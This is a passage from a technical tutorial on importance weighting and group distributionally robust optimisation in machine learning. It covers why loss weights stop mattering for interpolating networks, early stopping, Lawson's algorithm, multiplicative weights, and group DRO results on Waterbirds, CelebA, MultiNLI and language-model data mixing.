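If losses are never negative and every weight is positive, the weighted training loss is zero exactly when every loss is zero. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and 256 therefore leaves the set of zero-loss solutions unchanged. A network that *interpolates* (fits every training example exactly) usually has many such solutions. Their predictions can differ outside the training data, and the optimisation path determines which solution training reaches.

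For squared loss and a linear model, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that the path ends in the same place whatever the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss. Each step adds

−η Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

to the parameter vector θ, where η is the step size. This is a combination of the training inputs. The weights change how much of each input goes into it, but cannot move θ in any other direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable θ fits all the examples, so training must end there if its error goes to zero.

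For example, take a linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with outcome 1. Gradient descent can only reach parameter vectors of the form (a, b, a + b), and the only one that fits both examples is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The vector (1, 1, 0) also fits them, but gradient descent can't reach it with any choice of weights. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the first step raises the prediction for the first example 1.7 times as much as for the second, but training still ends at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3).

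Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

### Separable classes and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the *logistic loss*, log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the model's output multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1, so m is positive when the prediction is right. The version for several classes is called *cross-entropy*. The loss never reaches zero. Once the model labels every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss further, so the parameters grow without limit, but the boundary between the classes depends only on their direction.

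*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when gradient descent trains a linear model on data that a straight boundary can separate, the direction of the model's parameter vector converges to that of the *maximum-margin separator*. This is the boundary farthest from the nearest training points, and it depends on where the points are, not on their weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for whole-number weights. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not move the separator.

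The shape of the loss explains what happens along the way. When m is large, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m), and

w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the output by log 256, or about 5.5. This matters a lot when outputs are around 5 but very little when they are around 500.

Suppose there is one training point of each class, at x = 0 and x = 1, and the point at 1 has weight w. The model's output is R(x − b), where b is the boundary and R the steepness. For a given R, the boundary with the lowest weighted loss is approximately

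b = 1/2 − log(w) / (2R).

With w = 256, the boundary is at 0.22 when R = 10 and at 0.47 when R = 100, and it approaches the midpoint as R grows. But R grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the remaining shift requires roughly squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes late training as a growing norm with a slowly rotating direction. The theorem therefore gives the end point of training, but training may stop long before reaching it.

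### Cats, dogs and 1,000 epochs

Byrd and Lipton (2019) showed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the effect of weights also fades in practical nonlinear networks. They trained a convolutional network, a common design for images, to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data. These weights depended on the label, as in a correction for label shift, but the arguments above apply to any positive weights.

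Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs the results for most weight ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. The same happened with images from CIFAR-10's other eight classes and with random noise. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which remove some of the randomness.

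Byrd and Lipton then varied the training:

| Change to training | Effect of the weights at the end |
|---|---|
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, here 0.001) | Partly restored |
| Batch normalisation (rescaling signals inside the network), in a residual network | Some effect remained; it vanished without the normalisation |
| Dropout (switching off a random half of the hidden units at each step) | Still faded |
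| Adam, a different optimiser | Still faded |
| Wrong labels for 5% of the training images | Very little effect |

L2 regularisation probably works by stopping the parameters from growing, which dropout does not do. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the effect of batch normalisation, since the final layer's parameters still became large.

The weights still had very little effect when wrong labels made the true classes overlap, though the network could still fit the training set. Without the wrong labels, the small effect might have had another explanation. A picture of a cat is almost never ambiguous, so the network might have been close to well-specified, and weights make little difference to a well-specified model.

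They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded again, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights had an effect early in training on CIFAR-10 images, and that the effect partly returned with L2 regularisation.

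### How far the theory reaches

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the maximum-margin theorem to weighted losses. For a linear model on separable data, bounded positive weights change neither the direction the model converges to nor the rate of convergence. After t steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant factor in this bound. That factor tends to be smaller when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the overlapping examples.

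Xu and colleagues' result for nonlinear networks is narrower. As an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the best network approaches the same maximum whatever the weights. Networks with the same margin can make different predictions, so weighting may still affect them. Their guarantee for the network's error on the target distribution weakens as the effective sample size falls, even when the training weights no longer matter.

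Zhai and colleagues let the weights change at every step, as in group DRO, provided that each weight settles at a positive value. They proved that, for squared loss and a wide enough network, weighted and unweighted training lead to nearly the same prediction at every input, and that the difference shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. Networks this wide behave almost like linear models throughout training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for them might not transfer to other networks.

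Weights may also stop mattering because unweighted training eventually does as well. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, divide the domain into cells, one around each training example, and separate the error at the examples from how much the predictions vary within each cell. Using equal weights multiplies their bound on the error at the examples by n times the share of the population in the largest cell. Long training can sometimes offset this factor by making the training loss small enough. That doesn't help with the error between the examples, which is where interpolating networks differ.

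### Why weights help early in training

If weights change only the path training takes, not where it ends, they can still help when training stops early. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains how, using a model small enough to solve exactly. Half of the classes are common and half are rare, and each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one.

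The model replaces the network's internal features with a freely adjustable vector for each training example. Its outputs are the product WH, where H contains these vectors and W is the final layer. Training minimises the squared difference between WH and a matrix Z of the correct labels, centred so that each column sums to zero. A singular value decomposition splits Z into patterns, each with a *singular value* σ that measures its size. With two common and two rare classes, there are three patterns. One distinguishes the common classes from each other, one distinguishes the common classes from the rare ones, and one distinguishes the rare classes from each other. Patterns that involve more examples have larger singular values.

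If the parameters start out very small and aligned with these patterns, the model learns each pattern independently. The learned fraction at time t is

1 / (1 + (σe^(2δ) − 1) e^(−2σλt)),

where e^(−δ) is the size of the starting parameters and λ is the pattern's *effective weight*, which is 1 without weighting. The fraction stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to 1. For very small starting values, and with time measured in units of δ, the rise happens at

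T = 1 / (σλ).

The learning time is therefore inversely proportional to the product of the singular value and the effective weight. Zhao and Thrampoulidis weight each class by the inverse square root of its frequency. Their formulas give the following values for R = 10.

| Distinction | σ | Time, unweighted | λ | Time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between common classes | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
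| Common from rare | 2.35 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Between rare classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the model takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, whereas with weights the ratio is at most √2 for any R, and only 1.13 here. Part of the speedup comes from the weights averaging 1.25 instead of 1. If we rescale them to average 1, the times become 0.38, 0.43 and 0.38. The model then learns to separate the common classes slightly later than it would without weights, and the rare ones much earlier. With or without weights, it eventually fits Z exactly, so the weights don't change the final fit.

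A real network learned these distinctions in the same order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a three-layer convolutional network on four handwritten digits from MNIST, two common ones with 100 images each and two rare ones with 10 each. With an unweighted loss, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other at about step 183. With a loss weighted in inverse proportion to class frequency, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. With batches of 64 images, step 183 is roughly the 50th pass over the data and step 70 roughly the 20th.

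These steps refer to the training images, though weighting also helped early on with rare digits in the test images. Weighting sped up the learning of rare digits in every combination tested, but the exact timing depended on the digits. When the rare digits were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start. The small model does not describe performance on new inputs, because its feature vectors belong to particular training examples. It also uses squared loss and milder weights than the experiment, so it explains the order of learning better than the exact steps.

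### When to stop, and how much weight decay

A reasonable stopping rule is to compute the weighted loss on held-out source examples after each epoch and keep the network with the lowest value. The weights still affect this loss because the network has not fitted the held-out examples. Wang and colleagues similarly chose the network with the best weighted accuracy on held-out data. In their two image tasks, this gave weighted training higher test accuracy than training until the network fitted every training example. However, the choice will be noisy if the held-out set has a small effective sample size. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies of real applications in which reweighting did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

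For *weight decay* (another name for L2 regularisation in ordinary gradient descent) to make the importance weights matter, it has to be strong enough to leave some training error. The earlier three-parameter example shows this with importance weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² added to the weighted squared loss. When μ = 0.1, the model predicts 0.96 for the heavier example and 0.79 for the lighter one, whereas equal weights give 0.94 for both. When μ = 0.001, the predictions are 0.9996 and 0.997, so the weights hardly matter.

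Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for wide networks with squared loss. If the penalised network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In their test with six digits, all three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but reached different ones with a penalty of 10. Training error can therefore be used to check the penalty in practice. If the network still fits nearly every example, the penalty is too weak for the importance weights to have a lasting effect.

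Byrd and Lipton object that this makes the strength of the weighting depend on the penalty, an apparently unrelated setting that there is no principled way to choose. Weighted held-out loss can be used to choose the penalty too, but that doesn't remove the objection. A network trained with the correct importance weights and an arbitrary penalty is not, in general, the best network for the target distribution.

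### Discarding examples instead of weighting them

Removing examples changes which points the network has to fit, so the effect can last through long training. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing part of one class clearly changed how many test images the network assigned to each class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Repeating examples is not a substitute for removing them, because it is the same as giving them whole-number weights. A weight of exactly zero removes an example, so the earlier results for positive weights do not apply to it.

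Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared weighting examples with removing them in networks of different sizes. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. They weighted the four combinations of hair colour and gender so that each contributed equally to the loss. The smallest network was wrong on 25.6% of test images in its worst group. For large networks that fitted all the training data, this error was over 60%, although their average error was lower.

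Their explanation is that a large network can use gender to predict hair colour for most people and memorise the exceptions. Weights do not prevent this, because the network can memorise a heavily weighted example as well as any other. Removing examples from the larger groups makes gender a less useful predictor, because the exceptions become a larger share of the data. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger models had lower error on the worst group. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data had about the same average and worst-group error as a small network trained on all of it. Stronger regularisation also reduced large networks' error on the worst group, but raised their average error.

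The same idea works with importance weights that depend on the input. If each training example is kept with probability w(x) divided by the largest weight, the remaining examples follow the target distribution. In the earlier hospital example, with weights of 5/9 and 5, this keeps all the older patients and one in nine of the younger ones, about 200 records out of 1,000. Weighting gives an effective sample size of 360, so it makes better use of the data if the model cannot fit every example. Removal makes more sense for a network that will fit every example, if enough data remain.

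### Losses that respond to weights or groups

Wang and colleagues blame the fading on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. They replace it with a loss that falls like 1/m^α for large m, for some α > 0. Multiplying such a loss by w no longer amounts to a fixed shift in the output. In the two-point example with α = 1, the best boundary for a given steepness becomes

b = 1 / (1 + √w),

which is about 0.06 for w = 256 however steep the model is. More generally, they proved that the boundary of a linear classifier trained with this loss depends permanently on the weights.

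The best weights for this loss are not always the importance weights, though. One theoretical setting had τ times as many training examples of the common class as of the rare one, but the two classes were equally frequent in use. The low-error guarantee there required a weight of around τ³ on the rare class, rather than the importance weight of τ. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier had an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance was severe. In experiments on CelebA and an imbalanced set of cats and dogs, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy.

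Another approach is to require a larger margin for some groups. Adding a constant to the output inside the exponential is equivalent to a weight, so its effect also fades. Multiplying the output by a group-dependent factor changes the boundary that training converges to. If the factor is 1/3 for the point at x = 1, the boundary converges to b = 0.25, where (1 − b)/3 = b, and that point has three times the margin of the other. The *vector-scaling loss* combines both adjustments. In Wang and colleagues' test on cats and dogs, it gave accuracy 2 percentage points higher than their own loss, but only after a wider search over its settings had raised its accuracy by 10 points from 58.6%. Cross-entropy on a balanced subset of the data was also competitive. The choice among these methods seems to matter less than careful tuning, at least on these small datasets.

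A simpler option is to refit only the last layer of the trained network with a weighted loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the case where this layer has fewer parameters than there are examples. Such a layer generally cannot fit every example, so ordinary weights can still affect the result.

### Large models and a single pass over the data

The results showing that the weights' effect fades assume that training continues until the network fits practically every example. A large language model may see most of its training text only about once, and the next word is often uncertain, so its loss stays well above zero. Because little of the text is repeated, each batch is close to a fresh sample from the source distribution. By the importance-weighting identity, the average weighted gradient equals the gradient of the loss on the target. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the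 weights' effect to fade in such a run. A direct test would train the same large model with different weights, for one pass over the data and for many.

The nearest evidence comes from *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which compares weighting the losses of rare languages with sampling those languages more often, in translation and language models trained on very unequal amounts of text from different languages. The sampling probabilities are proportional to the size of each language's dataset raised to the power 1/τ. This is equivalent to flattening the weights that would give all languages equal shares by raising them to the power 1 − 1/τ, so τ = 5 corresponds to an exponent of 0.8.

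If every step uses the whole dataset, weighting and resampling are identical. With small batches, weighting is noisier. In one model trained to translate English into Czech (56 million sentence pairs) and Romanian (600,000), the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with resampling. At τ = 5, the average squared weight is about 8.3, so a weighted batch is effectively about an eighth of its actual size. The model took longer to train with weighting, but eventually reached the same validation loss as with resampling. The extra emphasis on Romanian mattered, because sampling in proportion to the amount of data left Romanian underfitted.

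Resampling has its own risk, because the model goes through the text in a rare language many times. The web collection used by Li and colleagues has 2,733 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 1 billion of Swahili. A training run of a trillion tokens that gave Swahili a share of 0.5% would go through the Swahili text five times. If English had a share of 5.67%, the same run would cover only about 2% of the English text. In one of the translation experiments, a model trained with strong resampling overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French.

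Li and colleagues therefore sample rare languages heavily at first and switch to proportional sampling halfway through. In a test with more languages, this raised BLEU, a standard translation score, by 3.1 points for the rarest languages and lowered it by 0.2 for the most common ones, compared with proportional sampling throughout. *XDoGE* (2025) also applies its language weights by repeated sampling, with the ordinary loss, so newer multilingual training can involve the same repetition.

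The number of passes over the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to whether weights will keep their effect. The examples with the largest weights are usually the scarcest, and resampling repeats them most often. If the model begins to memorise them, weighting them more heavily will do little to improve its accuracy on new inputs of the same kind. It is safer to count passes separately for each group and to stop increasing a group's share once its held-out loss stops falling.

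## Reweighting repeatedly towards the largest errors

Minimising the largest error in a target region requires weights that depend on the model's errors, which are unknown until a model has been fitted. The usual solution is to fit a model, raise the weights where its errors are large, fit again, and repeat. The target region stays fixed throughout, and each step is an ordinary weighted fit.

### Lawson's algorithm

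The method comes from numerical analysis. *An algorithm for real and complex rational minimax approximation* (2019) traces it to work by Lawson in 1961 on approximating functions by polynomials and similar formulas. It has three steps:

1. Fit the model by weighted least squares, starting with equal weights.
2. Multiply the weight of each point by the absolute size of its error.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, and return to step 1.

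In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to y = x² between 0.8 and 1, the first fit is the importance-weighted line, 1.8x − 0.807. It is off by 0.0067 at both ends of the region and by 0.0033 in the middle, so the first update doubles the weight of the ends relative to the middle. The next line is therefore slightly higher. The slope never changes, because the errors are symmetric about 0.9.

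| Refits | Fitted line | Worst error | Weighted root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x − 0.8067 | 0.0067 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1.8x − 0.8059 | 0.0059 | 0.0037 |
| 2 | 1.8x − 0.8056 | 0.0056 | 0.0040 |
| 5 | 1.8x − 0.8053 | 0.0053 | 0.0045 |
| Limit | 1.8x − 0.8050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

The last column helps us decide when to stop, because no line can have a worst error below the figure it gives. Each fitted line minimises the weighted average of squared errors for its weights, and that average can't exceed the largest squared error. After five refits, we therefore know that the smallest achievable worst error lies between 0.0045 and 0.0053.

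Zhang and Han (2024) proved in *A convergence analysis of Lawson's iteration* that, for polynomials, this lower limit never falls from one refit to the next. Their result covers any update that multiplies each weight by the error raised to a power β between 0 and 2. The guaranteed progress is greatest at β = 1, Lawson's original choice.

Progress can still be slow. In the example, the worst error is about 0.0051 after ten refits, and halving the remaining gap takes about twice as many refits. Points next to 0.8, 0.9 and 1 have almost the same error as those three, so the weights of these neighbouring points shrink slowly. The algorithm can also settle on the wrong answer, as *The L_q-weighted dual programming of the linear Chebyshev approximation* (2023) points out. If a fitted curve passes exactly through a point that matters for the final answer, that point's weight becomes zero, and no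 later multiplication can restore it.

### Why the largest errors end up equal

The weights stop changing only when every point that still has weight has the same absolute error, because multiplying by the error and normalising would otherwise change them. In the example, only three points keep any weight: a quarter each at 0.8 and 1, and a half at 0.9. The curve is 0.005 above the line at 0.8 and 1, and 0.005 below it at 0.9.

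The signs alternate because of how least squares works. If rᵢ is the error at xᵢ, a weighted least-squares line satisfies

Σ wᵢ rᵢ = 0 and Σ wᵢ rᵢ xᵢ = 0,

so Σ wᵢ rᵢ g(xᵢ) = 0 for every straight line g. Suppose the errors changed sign only once from left to right. We could then pick a line g that changes sign at the same place, and every term of the sum would have the same sign, so the sum could not be zero. The errors must therefore change sign at least twice.

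This pattern also proves that the line is the best one. A line with a worst error below 0.005 would have to be above the fitted line at 0.8, below it at 0.9 and above it again at 1. But the difference between two straight lines is a straight line, which can't change sign twice.

### A game between a learner and an adversary

The same alternation works for other models, and for groups of examples instead of single points. It is easiest to describe as a game. A *learner* chooses a model f, and an imaginary *adversary* chooses weights q₁, …, q_m for the m groups, which add up to 1. The learner pays the weighted loss

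Σ q_g L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the average loss in group g. If the adversary chooses second, all the weight goes to the group with the highest loss, so the learner's best model is the one with the lowest worst-group loss.

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) considers games in which the players have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, the result is then the same whichever player goes first. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) proves something similar for models with convex losses (bowl-shaped, without separate valleys). For these models, some fixed set of weights makes the worst-case solution a minimiser of the weighted average loss. For the line, these weights are a quarter, a half and a quarter. A worst-case problem can therefore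 be written as a weighted-average problem, but finding the right weights requires solving the worst-case problem.

The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the right weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best model has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a model with a worst loss of 1.

### The multiplicative update and its step size

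Always putting all the weight on the group with the largest current loss makes training unstable. Suppose a model predicts the same number f for everyone, and every outcome is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. The squared losses are f² and (1 − f)², and minimising their weighted average gives f = q_B, the weight on group B. The worst-group loss is smallest at f = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. But if all the weight goes to the worst group before each refit, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

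The remedy is to limit how far the weights can move in one round. Let the adversary choose the new weights q to maximise

η Σ q_g L_g − Σ q_g log(q_g / q_g^old).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old weights, and the *step size* η sets how much a high loss counts against it. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights still adding up to 1, gives

q_g = q_g^old exp(η L_g) / Z,

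where Z is the sum of the numerators. This is the *multiplicative weights* update. After many rounds, the logarithm of a group's weight has grown in proportion to its total loss so far. Lawson's update has the same form, with the logarithm of the error in place of the loss and a step size of 1.

In the two-group example, let the initial weights be 0.9 and 0.1. With η = 1 and a full refit in each round, the prediction goes from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47. With η = 8, it overshoots and eventually alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98, so in each of these rounds one of the two groups has a loss of about 0.96. The average of these alternating predictions is still 0.5.

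Averaging is also what the general theory relies on. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, survey versions of this update that researchers in several fields discovered independently. If losses lie between 0 and 1, their bound implies that the adversary's average payoff over T rounds is below the average loss of the worst group by at most

η + log(m) / (ηT).

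If the losses are convex and the learner finds the best model for the current weights in every round, the average of all the models has a worst-group loss within the same distance of the lowest possible. The first term in that distance comes from overreacting, and the second from starting slowly. Their sum is smallest when η = √(log(m)/T). With m = 4 groups and T = 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.012, and the average model's worst-group loss is within 0.024 of the lowest possible.

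A small step also averages out noise in the measured losses, which matters when each round uses only a small batch of examples. Suppose one group's true loss is 1 higher than another's, and the measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With η = 0.01, over 100 rounds the true difference adds 1 to the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, while the random errors typically add or subtract only 0.1. With η = 1, the random error from a single batch could change the logarithm by 1. But too small a step leaves the weights almost where they started, so training hardly differs from ERM. People who train neural networks usually keep one network from the run instead of an average, so they can't rely on averaging to cancel oscillations.

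### Group DRO in neural networks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues turned this game into a practical way to train large networks on named groups. At each step, the algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × loss). It then normalises the weights and takes a gradient step on that example, scaled by the group's new weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time. For convex losses, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

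They tested it on three tasks where a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- **Waterbirds.** The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA.** This is the earlier task of recognising blond hair. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs show blond men.
- **MultiNLI.** The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". In only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs does the second sentence contain such a word and still follow from the first.

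Each group is a combination of a clue and a correct label, so training requires both. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 (97.3) | 76.9 (97.4) | 6.7 (93.8) | 86.0 (93.2) |
| CelebA | 41.1 (94.8) | 41.1 (94.7) | 25.0 (94.6) | 88.3 (91.8) |
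| MultiNLI | 65.7 (82.5) | 66.4 (82.0) | 66.0 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) |

With standard training, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so the weights had hardly any training loss to act on. Early stopping alone made ERM much worse on the two image tasks, because a network that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the rare groups first. The large gains came from combining group DRO with early stopping. A much stronger L2 penalty had a similar effect on the image tasks, with worst-group accuracies of 84.6% and 86.7%, but it did not help on MultiNLI.

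Even then, the smallest groups had the largest gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss in the objective, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. On Waterbirds with the L2 penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high shifted the errors to the larger groups.

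### Comparison with balancing the data

A much simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. This amounts to using fixed importance weights for a target distribution with equal-sized groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues compared it with group DRO after tuning the L2 penalty and stopping time for each method. The figures are again worst-group test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
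|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image tasks, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it emphasised the rare group too much and the others too little. Fixed weights based on group size don't account for a rare group that is already easy or a common one that is hard.

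Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups, by reweighting or discarding examples, matched the best methods of the time on the standard benchmarks. Balancing was also faster and had no extra settings to tune. Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models and much less during training. Some of the apparent benefit of a complicated method may therefore come from selecting the model by its worst-group accuracy, which can be done with any training method.

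Discarding examples also has some theoretical support. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a maximum-margin classifier, cutting all groups to the same size can reduce the worst-group error when the inputs have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). Such a classifier depends on its most extreme training points, and a larger group is likely to contain more of them.

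Given these results, balancing is the natural method to try first when the groups with high error are the rare ones. Repeated reweighting is worth the extra tuning if the worst-group error on held-out data stays high after balancing, or if the groups with high error are not rare.

### Language models in 2023 and 2026

In language-model training, the groups can be sources of text, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a small model of 280 million parameters with group DRO over such sources, then used the resulting weights as sampling proportions for a model of 8 billion parameters. On The Pile, a public collection of text, the large model's average accuracy on tasks given with a few examples was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the default proportions. It reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.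 It also predicted text from every source better, including sources whose share the method had reduced.

The small model therefore only has to produce a useful mixture, and the large one trains with an ordinary loss on resampled text. This avoids running an unstable game at full scale, but it assumes that the sources that are hard for a small model are also the right ones to emphasise for a model 30 times larger.

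Fine-tuning is a harder setting for group DRO, because the dataset is small and each batch contains few of the groups. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Each label consists of one of nine codes, such as shared decision-making, and usually one of 38 sub-codes. The training set had only 1,268 sentences. Their method changes group DRO in several ways:

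- It averages each group's loss over recent batches instead of reacting to the latest one.
- It compares this loss with the average for the groups in the current batch.
- It replaces the exponential update with one that can set a group's weight to exactly zero.
- It multiplies the training loss of hard groups by a limited factor, and never multiplies any group's loss by less than 1.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, were as follows. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

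| Training | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 | Average validation loss over the nine codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.85 | 64.90 | 0.328 |
| Standard group DRO | 76.74 | 63.55 | 0.301 |
| STaR-DRO | 79.98 | 66.03 | 0.293 |

Standard group DRO lowered the average loss over the groups but made the labels less accurate. It also reduced both F1 scores for the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and raised both only for the largest model, which has 70 billion. STaR-DRO did better than standard group DRO at all four sizes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it improved sub-code F1 at every size but slightly lowered code F1 for the smallest model (77.78 against 77.86).

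The 3-billion model's improvement of 1.13 points in code F1 is small, and Fodeh and colleagues report no margins of error. The improvement also depends on how they defined the groups. With four other groupings, code F1 ranged from 78.82 to 79.21, hardly different from the score with ordinary fine-tuning. Sub-code F1 was less sensitive to the choice of groups, at 65.4 or above for every grouping.

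Their tests show that the useful range of step sizes can be narrow. With the default settings, the two groups with the most weight had about 0.245 each, compared with 0.111 under equal weights. More aggressive settings put over 94% of the weight on two groups, while weak ones left every group between 0.093 and 0.113. The two groups favoured by the default settings were also the two most common codes, which together made up more than 65% of the labels. The update adds nothing for groups missing from a batch, and each batch had only three examples, so a group's weight may partly reflect how common it is, not just how hard it is.

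Stronger regularisation still helped in 2026, when raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed its range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

### When a high loss means noise

Repeated reweighting gives more weight to examples with a high loss so that the model will fit them better. The extra weight doesn't help when the loss is high because the label is wrong or the outcome is unpredictable, and it makes the model less accurate on other inputs.

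A single wrong value can spoil the line that Lawson's algorithm finds. Suppose the region from 0.8 to 1 contains 1,000 points, and somebody recorded the value at x = 0.9 as 0.91 instead of 0.81. A line fitted with equal weights moves by about 0.0001. The line with the lowest worst error must pass through 0.86 at x = 0.9, halfway between the wrong value and the correct values beside it. Its worst error on correct data is therefore 0.05, ten times the 0.005 possible without the mistake.

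Unpredictable outcomes cause the same problem when the weights apply to whole groups. In the two-group example, adding noise with a variance of 1 to group A's outcomes raises its loss to f² + 1, which is at least as high as group B's for any prediction between 0 and 1. The weights therefore move entirely to group A, and the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0. Group A's loss drops only from 1.25 to 1, while group B's rises from 0.25 to 1. Added noise had a similar effect in the kidney-transplant experiment described earlier.

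Group labels partly protect the weights from the effect of wrong labels. If the weights depend on each group's average loss, a few wrong labels hardly affect the weight of a large group, but they affect a small group more. Suppose three of the 56 waterbirds on land had the wrong label, and a network gave each of these labels a probability of 0.001. The cross-entropy loss for each would be 6.9, so the three images would add 0.37 to the group's average loss. Group labels also don't help when a whole group is noisier than the others.

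*Clipping* each loss at a maximum value limits the effect of a single example. With a maximum of 1, the three images could add no more than 0.054 to the group's average. But clipping also understates the loss on examples that the model really does get badly wrong. If training also uses the clipped loss, an example above the limit has no gradient and the model stops learning from it, so it seems better to clip only the losses that set the weights.

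For single points, even clipping the errors is not enough, because the weights multiply from round to round. If an outlier's clipped error is only twice that of the other points, its weight relative to theirs still grows about 1,000-fold in ten rounds. Limiting the weight itself is more reliable. The worst-subpopulation objective limits each weight to ten times its original value when the minimum subpopulation is 10%. The wrong value among the 1,000 points would then have at most 1% of the total weight and would move the line by only about 0.001. STaR-DRO's limit on its multipliers works in a similar way for groups. Its averaging over recent batches helps with chance variation between batches, but not with wrong labels, because they are the same on every pass.

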